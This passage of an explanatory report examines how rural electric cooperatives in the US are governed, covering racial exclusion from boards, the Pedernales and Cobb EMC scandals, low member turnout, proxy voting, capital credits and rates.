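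Mecklenburg's election system shows what members lost because the Act didn't cover them. Each director represented a district, but every member voted on every seat. If 57% of voters are white and people vote along racial lines, white voters can fill the whole board, including the seats for mostly Black districts. Leifermann and Quesenberry note that most governments had abandoned this system because it dilutes Black votes, while many cooperatives still used it.

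Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 came closer to helping the plaintiffs, because it forbids discrimination in federally funded programs and Delta had federal loans. The court held that the loans paid for power lines, not elections, so only discrimination in electric service would count. The judge found that mostly Black neighborhoods got better service. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of Title IX, a parallel law against sex discrimination in education, but in 1988 Congress extended both laws to everything a funded institution does. Paul Sonn of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Quesenberry that a court could no longer dismiss such a suit on the old grounds. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove discrimination.

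Most states did not regulate cooperatives' rates because the members governed them, yet the courts declined to intervene in their elections because they were private. Steve Suitts, the council's director, complained to Pace that cooperatives sat between government and the private sector and got "the benefit of the worst abuses of both." A cooperative that owned a data center would probably be in the same position unless its lender, its state or its own bylaws set rules for its elections.

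### Counting directors

ACORN International, a federation of community organizing groups, has since tried to measure how much the boards have changed. Its first survey, in 2016, covered 313 Southern boards and found about 90 Black directors among 3,000, according to *Being black still a barrier to rural cooperative board membership* from ILSR, a group that promotes local ownership. ACORN International's *Electric Cooperative Board Diversity is a Failure in the South* reports on a repeat of the survey in 2021, in the same twelve states that the council had studied. Directors were 93.1% white and 6.3% Black, while 20% of the states' residents were Black. The table compares some of the 2021 results with the council's earlier figures, as Pace reported them.

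| State | Black share of population in cooperative areas, early 1980s | Black share of directors, 1981–83 | Black share of directors, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 24% | 5.0% | 16% |
| North Carolina | 22% | 4.3% | 15% |
| Alabama | 21% | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| Mississippi | 37% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Louisiana | 28% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Arkansas | 17% | 1.7% | 0% |

The council had federal filings for all 3,035 directors, while ACORN's researchers judged race from photographs and other public information. They could classify only 2,190 of the 3,127 directors they identified in 2021. Only 31% of Mississippi's cooperatives published who their directors were, and one Alabama cooperative, Pioneer, took its pictures down after being singled out in the 2016 report. Even if every director the researchers could not classify was white, the Black share would be about 4.4%, double the share in the early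 1980s. ACORN's comparison with whole states is also rough, because it includes city residents whom cooperatives do not serve.

A count of Black directors also doesn't show who picked them. Mecklenburg had two in 1996, and Tucker said that Black communities had nominated neither. In an essay published alongside Leifermann and Wehner's history, Suitts argued that boards chose a few Black members to blunt criticism, much as some counties had once registered a few Black voters. Twin Counties, where the reformers had lost heavily, had nine directors in 2018, all men and only one a person of color, according to Southerly's *Southern communities revitalize their connection to electric co-ops* (2018).

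*Beyond Backward* (2022), ACORN International's national survey of electric cooperatives, found that 87% of the directors whose sex the researchers could determine were men. Of the 697 boards whose racial makeup they could assess, 11 had a nonwhite majority.

### Roanoke Electric

One of the eleven was Roanoke Electric in northeastern North Carolina. By 1996 five of its nine directors were Black, as were 53% of its members, but reaching that level of representation had taken more than a decade. In 1970 two white directors died and the board proposed two more white men. Black members, hundreds of whom regularly came to annual meetings, broke up the meeting rather than accept them, and two Black directors joined the board. One was Matthew Grant, later its president, who told Quesenberry that the white directors then enlarged the board to dilute the newcomers' votes. The enlargement lasted several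 years.

Through persistent attendance at meetings, Black members first unseated a white incumbent in 1981, with a candidate they nominated from the floor. The board appointed the next two Black directors, and the appointment that gave Black directors a majority passed because one white director broke with the others.

Hiring changed more clearly at Roanoke than at Dixie. Grant said that the cooperative had previously hired Black people only for manual work and that the new majority opened administrative jobs to them. By 1996 Black employees made up 40% of a staff of 62, and an independent committee monitored hiring.

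Most of Roanoke's members still do not vote. Turnout rose sharply in 2021, after the cooperative introduced online voting, but only to about 10%, and no incumbent had an opponent.

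## Scandal and reform at Pedernales and Cobb

Proxies and board-picked candidates also protected the directors of Pedernales, the country's largest electric cooperative. Its members complained mainly about money. Lyndon Johnson had founded the cooperative in the Texas Hill Country in 1938, as a young congressman, and by 2008 it had more than 225,000 members in 24 counties. It charged less than the state's investor-owned utilities, and the ratings firm J.D. Power ranked it first in the country for customer service. Bennie Fuelberg had managed it since 1976.

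### One name for each seat

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Governance and Financial Accountability of Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2009), the record of a hearing in June 2008, describes how Pedernales chose its board. Each of the seven voting directors appointed one person, sometimes a relative, to a nominating committee. The committee nominated one candidate for each seat, and only its candidates appeared on the ballot. Members who signed their votes over to the board's proxy committee could win gift certificates, televisions and other prizes donated by the cooperative's vendors. When write-in candidates ran, the directors used thousands of proxies to defeat them. Nobody had beaten the official slate for at least 30 years.

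John Watson, a member who had been asking for more openness, found that the board itself had appointed all seven voting directors and all ten advisory directors, apparently to seats that fell vacant mid-term. Their average tenure was 22 years. Smith treats proxies and obstacles to challengers as common problems among cooperatives, so Pedernales was unusual mainly for its size.

Outside supervision had also declined. In the 1980s Pedernales Electric Cooperative bought back its federal debt at a discount and began borrowing on the bond market, which presumably ended most of the federal lender's oversight. In 1995 Texas let cooperatives opt out of state rate regulation if their members agreed, and in 1999 it ended the state commission's general authority over them. Troy Fraser, who chaired the state senate committee responsible for electricity, recalled in *Prepared Statement of Troy Fraser*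 (2008) that legislators had relied on members to vote out bad directors. But the ballot at Pedernales had listed no alternative candidates.

### What the money went on

In January 2007 the *San Antonio Express-News* reported what Pedernales paid its directors, using a Form 990, the yearly return that tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS. Watson and six other members then took three candidates to the nominating committee. They asked Fuelberg whether the bylaws prevented the committee from naming two people for one seat. He said they did not, but that he could not remember it happening in about 40 years. The committee renominated the incumbents, and the board ignored the members' proposal to change the election rules.

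In May 2007 a small group of members sued over directors' pay, unpaid capital credits and the board's secrecy. According to KUT's *Former Pedernales Electric Cooperative Manager Guilty Of Felony Theft* (2010), testimony that November revealed a $2 million deferred pay plan for Fuelberg, unknown to members. He had also received $375,000 for signing it, on top of a salary of nearly $400,000. Together the directors paid themselves over $1 million a year, and they gave themselves and their dependents free health insurance for life. Their president, Bud Burnett, drew another $190,000 a year as an employee with, in Fraser's words, "no real job duties." Over five years Fuelberg and the board spent $700,000 on purchases including luxury hotels, restaurants, chocolates and Celine Dion tickets, and nobody had to approve the credit card bills.

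Prosecutors instead charged Fuelberg over a smaller set of payments that he had kept from the board. The Texas Court of Appeals' *Walter Demond v. The State of Texas* (2014) describes them in detail. Walter Demond was a partner at Clark Thomas, the law firm that had represented Pedernales for decades. According to the state, Fuelberg had Demond hire Curtis Fuelberg, his brother, as a lobbyist in 1996. Every six months the firm billed the cooperative $30,000 for "regulatory and legislative services" and used the money to cover $5,000 a month of Curtis's pay. In 2003 the firm also began paying $2,000 a month to William Price, a former director's son, who did no legal work for the cooperative. Demond then began adding $7,000 to each monthly bill without explanation. When the cooperative's legal services manager asked what it was for, Fuelberg told Demond to ignore the question and send the bills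 directly to him.

By 2007 the payments totaled $716,000, or about $3 per member over ten years. Pedernales took in $544 million in 2008 alone. Carlos Higgins, a member for 34 years, told the House committee that a loss spread over so many households might never be large enough for anyone to notice. Members were also getting reliable power at a fair price, so they had little reason to ask questions.

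The members' lawsuit did not uncover these payments either. The Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Reply to Petition for Discretionary Review* (2015) notes that the suit concerned other matters and mentioned neither Curtis Fuelberg nor Price. Juan Garza, the new general manager, hired Navigant Consulting to examine ten years of the cooperative's affairs, and Navigant reported the payments in December 2008. Some documents were missing or destroyed, and some witnesses refused interviews. Navigant also found that the cooperative, a half-billion-dollar business, did not use budgets, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *A Review of The Investigative Report on the Pedernales Electric Cooperative, Inc* (2009).

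The slate at Pedernales had gone unbeaten for nearly two decades before the first payment to Curtis Fuelberg, so control of the ballot clearly came first. An elected challenger might still not have found a $5,000 item inside a law firm's bill, and a rate regulator might have missed it too. The board's own pay and expenses would have been much harder to hide from a new director.

### The settlement and the criminal cases

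Fuelberg and Burnett announced their departures in November 2007, soon after lawyers questioned them under oath. The board agreed to return $7.3 million in capital credits, or about $32 per member. Garza denied that the cooperative had been hoarding members' money. He said members' equity was about 35% of its assets, below an industry average of just over 40%.

The parties settled in March 2008. Pedernales accepted an outside investigation, and in return the members gave up their claims against its directors, managers and lawyers, including claims over conduct not yet discovered. Nearly 300 members objected, and two appealed after the judge approved the terms. Insurance covered $2.4 million of the $4 million in legal fees and the cooperative paid the rest, so members were in effect helping to pay both sides. Higgins called the settlement "awful." Garza thought it was the best deal available,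 because the lawyers were charging at least $500 an hour and the case was distracting the staff.

The settlement could not prevent a criminal prosecution. A grand jury indicted Fuelberg and Demond in June 2009, and in December 2010 a jury convicted Fuelberg of theft, money laundering and misapplying property he held in trust. KWHI's *Fuelberg Appeal Continues* reports that he was sentenced to ten months in jail and five years' probation. Fuelberg had testified that he regretted not telling the board about hiring his brother, but Demond testified at his own trial that Fuelberg had told him the board knew. Demond's jury also convicted him on three counts and recommended suspended ten-year sentences, to which the judge added 500 days in jail.

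Both men argued on appeal that the trial judge, Dan Mills, should have stepped aside because he was a member of Pedernales. Anyone who wanted electricity in its territory had to be a member. The appeals court ordered a new hearing on the point, according to Hays Free Press' *Former PEC general manager gets new day in court*. It eventually decided that Mills had at most $5 at stake. In November 2014 the Texas Court of Appeals reversed Demond's theft conviction but upheld the other two, with changes to the judgment. It also rejected Fuelberg's objection to the judge. In January 2015 the state was urging Texas's highest criminal court not to hear Fuelberg's case.

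In its decision about Mills, the court said that members' capital credit accounts "in no way equate to an ownership interest in the PEC." Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee, who had pressed for the House hearing, had told the hearing nearly the opposite, that members held legal title to a piece of their cooperative's equity. The court was answering a narrow question about a judge's possible bias, but its comparison of Mills's interest in cheaper power to that of any utility customer fits poorly with the usual case for leaving cooperatives unregulated.

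### What happened to the reforms

In late 2007 the old board, under pressure from the lawsuit, the newspapers and two state legislators, changed the election rules. Members could now get on the ballot by petition, and anyone voting by mail could choose among all the candidates instead of handing the board a proxy. The first election under the new rules, in June 2008, drew 58 candidates for five seats. Over 30,000 members, about 13% of the total, voted and elected five new directors.

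The board opened its meetings to members and posted videos of them online, along with its tax filings. It abolished the president's paid job and set up a committee to review directors' expenses. That summer, Watson still had to wait to read recent board minutes while the cooperative blacked out parts of them, and members' bills did not yet show their capital credits. Higgins was more worried about the bylaws. He told the House committee that they left all the power with the board, so it could legally cancel every reform whenever it liked.

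Members later adopted a bill of rights at an annual meeting, according to the blog Texas Vox, and it included open records and open meetings. State representative Patrick Rose wanted the same guarantees in state law, where no board could remove them. Fraser's Senate Bill 921 would have given members of every Texas electric cooperative access to board meetings and certain records. The state senate passed it in April 2009, and a House committee then backed it by 13 votes to none, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 921* (2009). The bill reached the House calendar on May 21 but went no further, according to LegiScan's *TX SB921* (2009).

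The state auditor had wanted to go further. In February 2009 he suggested that legislators require each cooperative to employ an internal auditor who would report to the board and publish findings for members every year. His own office had not audited Pedernales, partly because it was unsure it had the legal authority. An internal auditor would have been more likely than the voters to catch an unexplained $7,000 on a monthly bill.

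The competitive elections have lasted without a state law, though members' interest has faded. In 2013 one of two seats had only one candidate, according to Hays Free Press' *PEC members elect two directors, welcome new executive*. Community Impact (2017) reported turnout of 8.7% in the two districts that voted that year. The contractor that collected the ballots called this very good compared with other cooperatives. In 2024 all three incumbents who ran were re-elected.

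A limit of four three-year terms has begun to force directors out. The Highlander reports that James Oakley, who left in 2025, was the first to reach it. The board's president, Emily Pataki, followed in 2026. That year two candidates ran for each of the two seats up for election, and the winners took 55.1% and 53% of the vote, according to Hays Free Press' *Pedernales Electric Cooperative members elect Carlos St. James, reelect Mark Ekrut*. Turnout was about 7.3%. If it was similar in both districts, roughly 4% of the members in each district voted for the winner. Pedernales still offers prizes at election time, now bill credits of up to $400, but members enter the drawing by voting instead of by giving their vote away.

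The board has not gone back to the old ballot, and a director can no longer expect to stay for 22 years. It is harder to tell whether the finances are better protected. The lack of a new scandal is only mildly reassuring, because the last one ran for a decade before outsiders noticed.

### Cobb's for-profit affiliate

Cobb Electric Membership Corporation, in the suburbs of Atlanta, had about 190,000 customers in 2011. Dwight Brown had run it since 1993. He also headed Cobb Energy, a for-profit company that operated the cooperative and charged it the cost of the work plus a markup. The markup reached 11%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Cooper told the House hearing that the cooperative had handed over its entire operation, including its trucks and light poles.

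The cooperative owned about 30% of Cobb Energy's stock but received no dividends, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Cobb EMC*. Brown and other shareholders held the rest, and prosecutors later alleged that Brown received regular dividends. In 2005 he nearly doubled the markup without the cooperative board's approval. The increase took effect five days after Cobb Energy announced it would pay $20 million to put its name on a performing arts center.

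Suppose the work costs $100 million a year. With an 11% markup, the cooperative pays $111 million. If the affiliate distributed the extra $11 million equally across its shares, a 30% owner would get $3.3 million back, while Cobb's cooperative would have got nothing. The markup is also an expense for the cooperative, so it reduces the surplus that would otherwise go into members' capital credits. Because the affiliate charges a percentage, it earns more when costs rise.

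Members could vote for the cooperative's directors but not for Cobb Energy's. An affiliate can therefore give insiders control of a cooperative's money without any change to the cooperative's bylaws or elections. Affiliates also have ordinary uses, and Rappahannock Electric in Virginia has since set one up to serve data centers. A cooperative that owned AI chips would probably hire another company to run them, and its members would then need to know who owned that company and who had approved its fee.

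### Four years without an election

*The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published an investigation of Cobb Energy in 2007, and members filed two lawsuits that autumn. They accused the cooperative's directors and officers of mismanagement, waste and self-enrichment through the affiliate, according to Courthouse News' *New Twist in Electricity Co-op's Troubles*. The two sides settled in December 2008, though some of the plaintiffs disliked the terms they signed.

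The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put the settlement at $98 million. The cooperative bore much of the cost, because it had to take on Cobb Energy's debts and pay $47 million to buy out that company's shareholders. Within days Brown received about $4.45 million for his contract, stock and accrued vacation. He did not have to retire until February 2011, and the cooperative then kept him on as a consultant at about $59,000 a month. Between the settlement and July 2011, when he left for good, he received about $6 million, plus $3.7 million from retirement and annuity plans, according to the newspaper's *Cobb EMC's ex-CEO was paid millions*.

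Cobb held no board elections between the 2007 lawsuit and November 2011. Directors stayed on after their terms expired and used the cooperative's lawyers against the members who had challenged them. In February 2011 the cooperative sued six of those members and one of their attorneys, accusing them of breaking the settlement by instigating a criminal investigation of Brown. It later dropped the case. The cooperative also asked a judge to let it rehire Brown as chief executive, saying an eleven-month search had found nobody better. Judge Stephen Schuster refused, and later voided a three-year consulting agreement under which Brown was claiming $1.8 million.

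The order of events was less straightforward at Cobb than at Pedernales. Board meetings were closed to members, but the clearest interference with voting came after the affiliate was in trouble. The directors put off elections, which kept them in control of the response to the scandal, including Brown's consulting work and the attempt to bring him back.

A grand jury indicted Brown on 31 counts in January 2011. A judge threw out the indictment because the courtroom had not been open to the public when the grand jury returned it, and one of Brown's lawyers could not get in. Prosecutors obtained a new 35-count indictment in July. Two years later, the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the first indictment, as Rankin reported in *Charges tossed against ex-CEO of Cobb EMC* (2013). The 35 counts were eventually reduced to seven, and Judge Robert Flournoy dismissed those too. He had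 already disqualified the district attorney, who had been in contact with a former director and lawyers in the case years before taking office. The state appealed, but by then it had prosecuted Brown for years without winning a conviction.

An internal audit found that Cobb and its subsidiaries had paid more than $86 million to Brown and to people or firms close to him. Some of that money may have paid for useful work, but the total is over a hundred times what Fuelberg diverted to his brother and Price, a diversion for which two men were convicted. Fuelberg hid his payments in another firm's bills, while much of Cobb's money went through a company whose existence was public.

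### Doing without a regulator

Newspapers and lawsuits exposed both scandals. At Pedernales, reporters started with a tax return. Even less information was available about Cobb, because the cooperative did not have to give details to regulators, legislators or its own members. Georgia's utility commission had authority over Cobb's territory and some of its financing, but not its prices or spending. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission declined to investigate a complaint about the cooperative.

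Garza told the House committee that the reforms at Pedernales proved that "the co-op system of member control works." Representative Tom Davis of Virginia likewise called cooperative democracy the strongest safeguard against waste. Events only partly support them. Early in 2007, members proposed candidates and a bylaw amendment, as a cooperative is supposed to allow, but neither effort succeeded. The board gave way in November, after its leaders had testified under oath and while legislators were threatening to intervene. Fraser said Texas had the power to impose full regulation or even dismiss the board. Once members had a real ballot, they used it, and they have kept it for eighteen years.

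A state commission might not have done better. Watson, who had watched Texas government for decades, thought its regulators were too often controlled by the industries they oversaw. A commission that looked only at rates might also have been satisfied with Pedernales, where rates were low. Representative Bill Sali of Idaho objected that new federal rules would raise bills at well-run cooperatives because of one that was badly run. The state auditor's proposal avoids some of these problems because it concerns access to the accounts rather than prices.

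At Cobb, a judge did part of a regulator's job. He decided whether the cooperative could rehire its chief executive and heard arguments over when it had to hold elections. He could act only because members had sued and gone back to court when the board resisted. The cooperative spent at least $13 million on legal fees over four years, or about $68 per customer, though insurance covered some of it.

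## How well member voting works across the country

Voting records are better evidence about the 830 distribution cooperatives than two scandals are, because they also cover cooperatives that never made the news. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a local-ownership group, obtained figures for 2006 to 2011 from the U.S. Department of Agriculture, which now runs the REA's old loan program. Its report, *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), found that more than 70% of cooperatives had turnout below 10%. The figures may leave out cooperatives that did not borrow from the department. *Electric Co-operatives* (2008), by Representative Jim Cooper, counted only 607 of 930 cooperatives as borrowers in 2005.

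The table compares four of ILSR's averages with the figures *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?* (Kenkel, 2016) gives for other elections. Kenkel holds a chair in cooperatives at Oklahoma State University.

| Election | Turnout |
|---|---|
| Kauai Island Utility Cooperative, Hawaii | 31% |
| Farmers Electric, Iowa | 17% |
| Roanoke Electric, North Carolina | 4% |
| Jackson Energy, Kentucky | just under 3% |
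| Cooperatives of all kinds, average | just over 6% |
| Stockholders in corporations | about 13% |
| City elections | about 21% |

The stockholder figure is not quite comparable because some stockholders have far more votes than others. Kenkel puts the share of stock voted at around 30%.

Turnout tends to be 20% to 30% in small, remote cooperatives and is often below 5% in those around large cities. A vote matters less in a large cooperative, and many suburban members do not know they belong to a cooperative.

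Smith and Loeb (2026) still cite ILSR's 70% figure in *Electric Cooperatives*, although the data behind that figure end in 2011. Turnout in recent elections at individual cooperatives looks much the same. At Egyptian Electric in Illinois, about 500 of more than 15,000 members, or 3%, voted in 2025, and three incumbents defeated a challenger. At Pedernales, where the ballot is far more open than it once was, turnout reached about 7% in 2026.

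Turnout was never very high. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) reports that most annual meetings in the early decades drew 20% to 30% of members. In 1937 an REA employee complained that not one cooperative in Indiana, Iowa or Ohio had called a meeting to elect its board. A poll of Texas members in the late 1940s found that two-thirds did not realize they owned their cooperative.

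### Four practices that protect incumbents

Members may skip elections because they are content, busy or unaware that they have a vote. Smith argues that boards also use four practices to keep turnout low and challengers out. Smith draws on earlier scholarship and conversations about particular cooperatives rather than a survey of bylaws, so the evidence shows that some boards use these practices but not how many.

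Some cooperatives count votes by electric meter, so four people who share a meter in a duplex have one vote among them, while a business with several meters may have several. The bylaws of Tri-County Electric in Texas allow each member only one membership, but members complain that the cooperative counts meters, which favors the owners of horse farms and oil businesses. Only some states elect the commission that regulates investor-owned utilities, though Smith thinks customers of those utilities are better off than cooperative members because they can vote for it. In North Carolina, Smith's main example, elected officials appoint the commission, so a household with one vote in its cooperative arguably has more direct influence than a Duke Energy customer.

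The second practice is proxy voting. At Citizens Electric in Missouri, the board appoints a committee to cast the votes of members who have signed a proxy. Each proxy stays in force until the member revokes it, so the committee can keep voting in director elections for years on behalf of a member who signed once and forgot. This probably explains why Citizens Electric regularly reported turnout above 90%, more than double that of any other cooperative in ILSR's data.

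Jeter and colleagues, by contrast, say that a member who cannot attend the meeting is effectively disenfranchised without a proxy. Smith answers that a mailed ballot solves the same problem and lets the member choose the candidate. Smith's argument is stronger, at least where the board or its employees collect the proxies. The REA evidently worried about this too. Its model law banned proxies unless the bylaws allowed them, and even then nobody could hold more than three.

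The 2009 election at Jackson Energy shows how proxies work in a contested race. Randy Wilson, a folk musician, and other volunteers spent weeks in parking lots and on doorsteps collecting the 500 signatures he needed to run. No sitting director had faced an opponent in the cooperative's 71 years. The cooperative had gathered hundreds of proxies, which it handed to members at the meeting with instructions to vote as they saw fit. Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151. ILSR interprets the instructions as meaning a vote for the incumbent. That is plausible, but nobody can tell how the members who gave their proxies would have voted themselves.

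Smith's third practice is obstructing candidates. Organizers said Blue Ridge Electric in South Carolina kept a woman off the 2025 ballot for supposedly paying one bill a day late, and that they could find no such rule in its bylaws. GreyStone Power in Georgia requires candidates to have at least average credit. A cooperative has some reason to be wary of a director who owes it money, but these tests exclude the members who have had the most trouble paying its rates. Challengers also need signatures, 15 at St. Croix Electric and 250 at Shenandoah Valley Electric.

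The last practice is holding elections at times and places that few members can make. Middle Georgia EMC serves seven counties but holds its vote in one church, midweek, for an hour and a half. All three directors up for election in 2025 kept their seats unopposed. In Montana, Park Electric voted at the county fairgrounds on a Friday afternoon in late October, according to Public News Service's *Biggest Hurdle for MT Electric Co-Ops?*. Lara Birkes, who ran for its board and lost, said members who were working or traveling could not take part. Outsiders also have trouble finding out when the meetings are. In 2014 a group called the Rural Power Project wrote to 288 Southern cooperatives asking about their annual meetings, and none acknowledged the letter.

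Better-run meetings do not necessarily bring high turnout. Egyptian Electric offered easy parking, hot dogs, a bluegrass band and five minutes for each candidate to speak, but 97% of its members did not vote.

When so few members attend, a small group can decide an election. Suppose a cooperative has 12,000 members, which Cooper gives as the median size, and a quorum of 1%, or 120 people. The meeting draws 130 people, of whom 50 are employees and their relatives, 20 are friends of the directors, and 60 are other members. If everyone in the first two groups votes for the incumbent, he wins 70 to 60 with the votes of about 0.6% of the membership, even if all the other members present oppose him.

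Raising the quorum to 5% would not remove the incumbent, because the meeting would then need 600 people, and he would typically stay in office if fewer came. With the low quorum, his opponents have a realistic chance of replacing him, since 11 more votes would have won them the seat.

### Owners who cannot sell

Shareholders in large corporations often ignore their companies too. In the 1930s Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means called the result a separation of ownership and control, in which managers run a business with little interference from its owners. Jeter and colleagues argue that corporations have since largely dealt with this problem through independent directors, activist investors and stronger federal rules, while electric cooperatives have hardly changed.

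Their argument starts with how little a member gains by paying attention. Suppose someone in the 12,000-member cooperative spends months studying its accounts and stops $120,000 of waste. If the saving is spread evenly, that person gets $10. A shareholder who expected to make such an improvement could first buy a large block of stock, and would then have enough votes to push the change through and receive a large part of the gain. Cooperative members cannot buy more votes, so nobody has a stake large enough to justify the work.

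Unhappy members of an electric cooperative also have no shares to sell. When disappointed shareholders in a corporation sell, the price falls, and a buyer may take over the company cheaply and replace its managers. Even the threat of a takeover can make managers more careful. Because the cooperative is usually a monopoly, its members also cannot take their business elsewhere without moving house. In most states, no commission reviews the cooperative's rates. The board election is therefore the main check on managers, and few members take part in it.

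Weak oversight has sometimes had serious consequences. Cooper describes a cooperative near Fort Worth that borrowed a billion dollars to buy a golf course, a hotel and a shopping mall, and then went bankrupt. One in Alabama held no board elections for 38 years. At Choctaw Electric in Oklahoma, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, the board raised members' bills by as much as $150 a year and gave the chief executive $2.1 million. Although these cases do not show that most cooperatives are badly run, they suggest that the scandals at Pedernales and Cobb were unusual mainly in their details. The conditions that allowed those scandals, inattentive members and no outside supervisor, are common.

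By the 1980s, investor-owned utilities had succeeded in only twelve attempts to buy cooperatives, the last in 1972. Between 1985 and 1995, cooperatives used a common fund to defeat 105 takeover attempts and territorial claims. Cooper objects that members' own equity paid for this defense, when some members might have preferred to sell. Mississippi Power once offered members of Coast Electric $1,700 each and a 10% rate cut. Such an offer is less generous than it looks, because the buyer also acquires the equity members have already paid in, but members could still reasonably want to consider it.

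Jeter and colleagues propose changing the law so that outsiders could bid for badly run cooperatives. In Tennessee, which they studied closely, they found no workable way to take over a cooperative without its management's consent. Their other proposal would keep cooperatives protected in return for building rural internet service, but put them under a stronger federal regulator.

The argument for takeovers is weaker than the argument that cooperatives have a problem. Jeter and colleagues cite a study of Spanish takeovers from 1991 to 1997 that found little sign that buyers had picked less profitable companies, although most of those deals were friendly. They also identify likely targets partly by profit ratios, but a cooperative that sells at cost ought to have low profits. If an investor-owned utility took over a cooperative, shareholders would replace members as owners, a change called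 demutualization. Members would receive a one-time payment and perhaps better management, but they would permanently lose their votes.

### Capital that members rarely see

In 2008 cooperatives held $31 billion of members' equity, which Cooper calculates as about $1,824 for each of their 17 million customers. That was a little over half of the $3,469 the average family had in checking and savings accounts. Few members knew about this equity. Their bills did not show how much of each payment became capital, and cooperatives seldom told them how much they had accumulated.

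Cooper accuses managers of holding on to this money for too long. In 2006, cooperatives' equity grew by $2 billion, but they refunded only $499 million, or about 1.6% of their total equity. NRECA, which usually defends cooperatives, commissioned reports in 1976, 1980 and 2005 that urged them to repay members faster. By 2005, 84% of eligible cooperatives were refunding something each year, compared with 12% (127 of 1,050) in 1975.

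A cooperative that repays credits after 20 years is returning the surpluses of 20 years ago, when it was probably smaller and prices were lower. Its refunds will therefore be smaller than its new surpluses even if it pays everyone on time, so the gap between new equity and refunds is not proof of hoarding.

Cooperatives that return no profits to members are harder to defend. Jeter and colleagues examined the 2015 tax returns of more than 25 randomly chosen cooperatives and found that nearly 40% had returned none, including all four Tennessee cooperatives in their published table. Those four buy power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, and cite contracts that require them to lower rates instead of paying refunds.

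That arrangement could suit members well if rates fell. But TVA's inspector general found that 50 local distributors, both cooperatives and city utilities, had cash reserves of 12.5% to more than 50%, compared with a normal range of 5% to 8%. Thirty-two of the 50 still raised rates in 2006. City utilities were among them, so the cooperative form is not solely at fault.

### Bills and service

The best defense of cooperatives with low turnout is that members don't vote because they are satisfied. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired the board of Kauai's cooperative, told ILSR that this was a convenient explanation for directors to believe, but only one of several. Members might also feel powerless, or not know enough about electricity to choose between candidates. But he had noticed that turnout, which ranged from the low 20s to 43% over the years, rose when prices were high or an issue was divisive.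 An observer of the early cooperatives similarly thought members acted only when something was seriously wrong.

If so, low turnout in a quiet year is not worrying in itself, as long as members can learn of problems when they arise and vote for someone else. The practices Smith describes are damaging because they interfere with both. High customer satisfaction does not prove that a cooperative is well governed, since Pedernales ranked first in the country for customer service while its manager was sending the cooperative's money to his brother.

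Prices are easier to compare, and on average cooperatives charge more. NRECA acknowledged in the 1990s that cooperatives' rates were 9% above those of neighboring investor-owned utilities. About 350 cooperatives charged at least 15% more than the nearest investor-owned utility, and another 175 charged 30% more. Loeb, a policy analyst at the Center for Progressive Reform, reports that in 2019 cooperative members' energy costs averaged 23% higher in 39 states. Cooperatives operate in 48 states, so the national gap may be smaller if those 39 were the states where they cost more. Energy costs also depend on usage, not just rates.

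Part of the difference comes from geography. At the time Cooper was writing, cooperatives had seven customers per mile of line and investor-owned utilities had 35, so each cooperative customer had to support five times as much line. The extra cost per customer is:

extra cost = yearly cost of a mile of line × (1/7 − 1/35)

The average cooperative household paid $102 a month in 2006. If that was 9% more than its neighbors paid, the difference was $8.40 a month, or about $101 a year. By the formula, a mile of line would have to cost only about $880 a year to explain the whole difference. That does not seem like much for maintaining and eventually replacing the poles and wire, so sparse territory could plausibly explain the average gap. Sparse territory is a less convincing explanation for a cooperative that charges 30% more, unless the territory is unusually empty or unusually expensive wholesale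 power explains part of the gap.

Capital credits narrow the difference a little further. About $7 of the $102 went into the member's equity, and Cooper estimates that a refund after 20 years is worth about half the original payment, or $3.50 in this case. Subtracting that amount reduces the monthly gap from $8.40 to about $5, but only if the cooperative pays refunds.

Reliability figures need the same adjustment. Cooperatives have five times as much line per customer, so storms can damage more of it and repair crews have to drive farther. A cooperative with longer outages than a city utility may therefore be no worse at its job.

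Boards can control some extra costs. NRECA estimated that mergers among the smallest cooperatives could save each of their customers at least $220 a year. When two North Carolina cooperatives merged in 2008, rates fell significantly for members of the smaller one, Harkers Island, though members of the larger one gained little. Cooper suspects that managers resist mergers because a combined cooperative needs only one manager.

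Smith blames poor governance for the cooperatives' heavy use of coal, which supplied 32% of their power in 2021 compared with about 20% nationally. Smith argues that accountable boards would have switched sooner to cheaper wind and solar power. Loeb offers another explanation, which is that many cooperatives still owe money on coal plants that they would have to repay even if they closed the plants. Building and refitting coal plants accounted for 75% of Seminole Electric's debt. A board with such debt might keep a plant open no matter how members elected the board.

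In 2009, a year after his critical essay appeared, Cooper recommended cooperatives as a model for health insurance. "It works real well," he said of electric cooperatives, according to Facing South's *Blue Dog points to electric co-ops in opposing public option* (2009). His criticism and his praise are compatible if cooperatives generally deliver power competently but treat their members poorly as owners.

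### What members have tried

Changing how elections are run has had some effect. Jackson Energy banned proxy voting soon after Wilson's defeat, and in 2013 a newcomer beat an incumbent there. Kauai lets members vote by mail, telephone or internet, posts videos from every candidate and has an outside agency count the ballots. Its high turnout may be partly due to these measures, but it is also a small, remote cooperative with a history of very high electricity rates.

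Roanoke's turnout was about 10% in 2021, when members could vote online, more than double its average for 2006 to 2011. Easier voting seems to have brought in more voters, but they had no choice of candidates because the incumbents were unopposed. Many cooperatives have done less to make voting easier. In 2019, fewer than half of Montana's allowed voting by mail, according to a report card that Public News Service cites.

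Lawsuits over capital credits have mostly failed. Members brought at least 14 class actions before 2013, and by 2018 courts had rejected the argument that state law entitled members to refunds. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that Alabama law did not require a cooperative to distribute its excess revenue in cash. A Florida court ruled the same year that members could give up their right to refunds in the bylaws they adopted.

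Smith instead proposes challenging elections through derivative lawsuits, in which members sue directors on the cooperative's behalf for breaking their duties to it. Members could ask a judge to order fairer voting. Many states limit directors' liability, so the outcome would depend on state law and the cooperative's bylaws. A suit would be stronger if the board had plainly broken a rule, but several of the practices Smith objects to are written into the bylaws.

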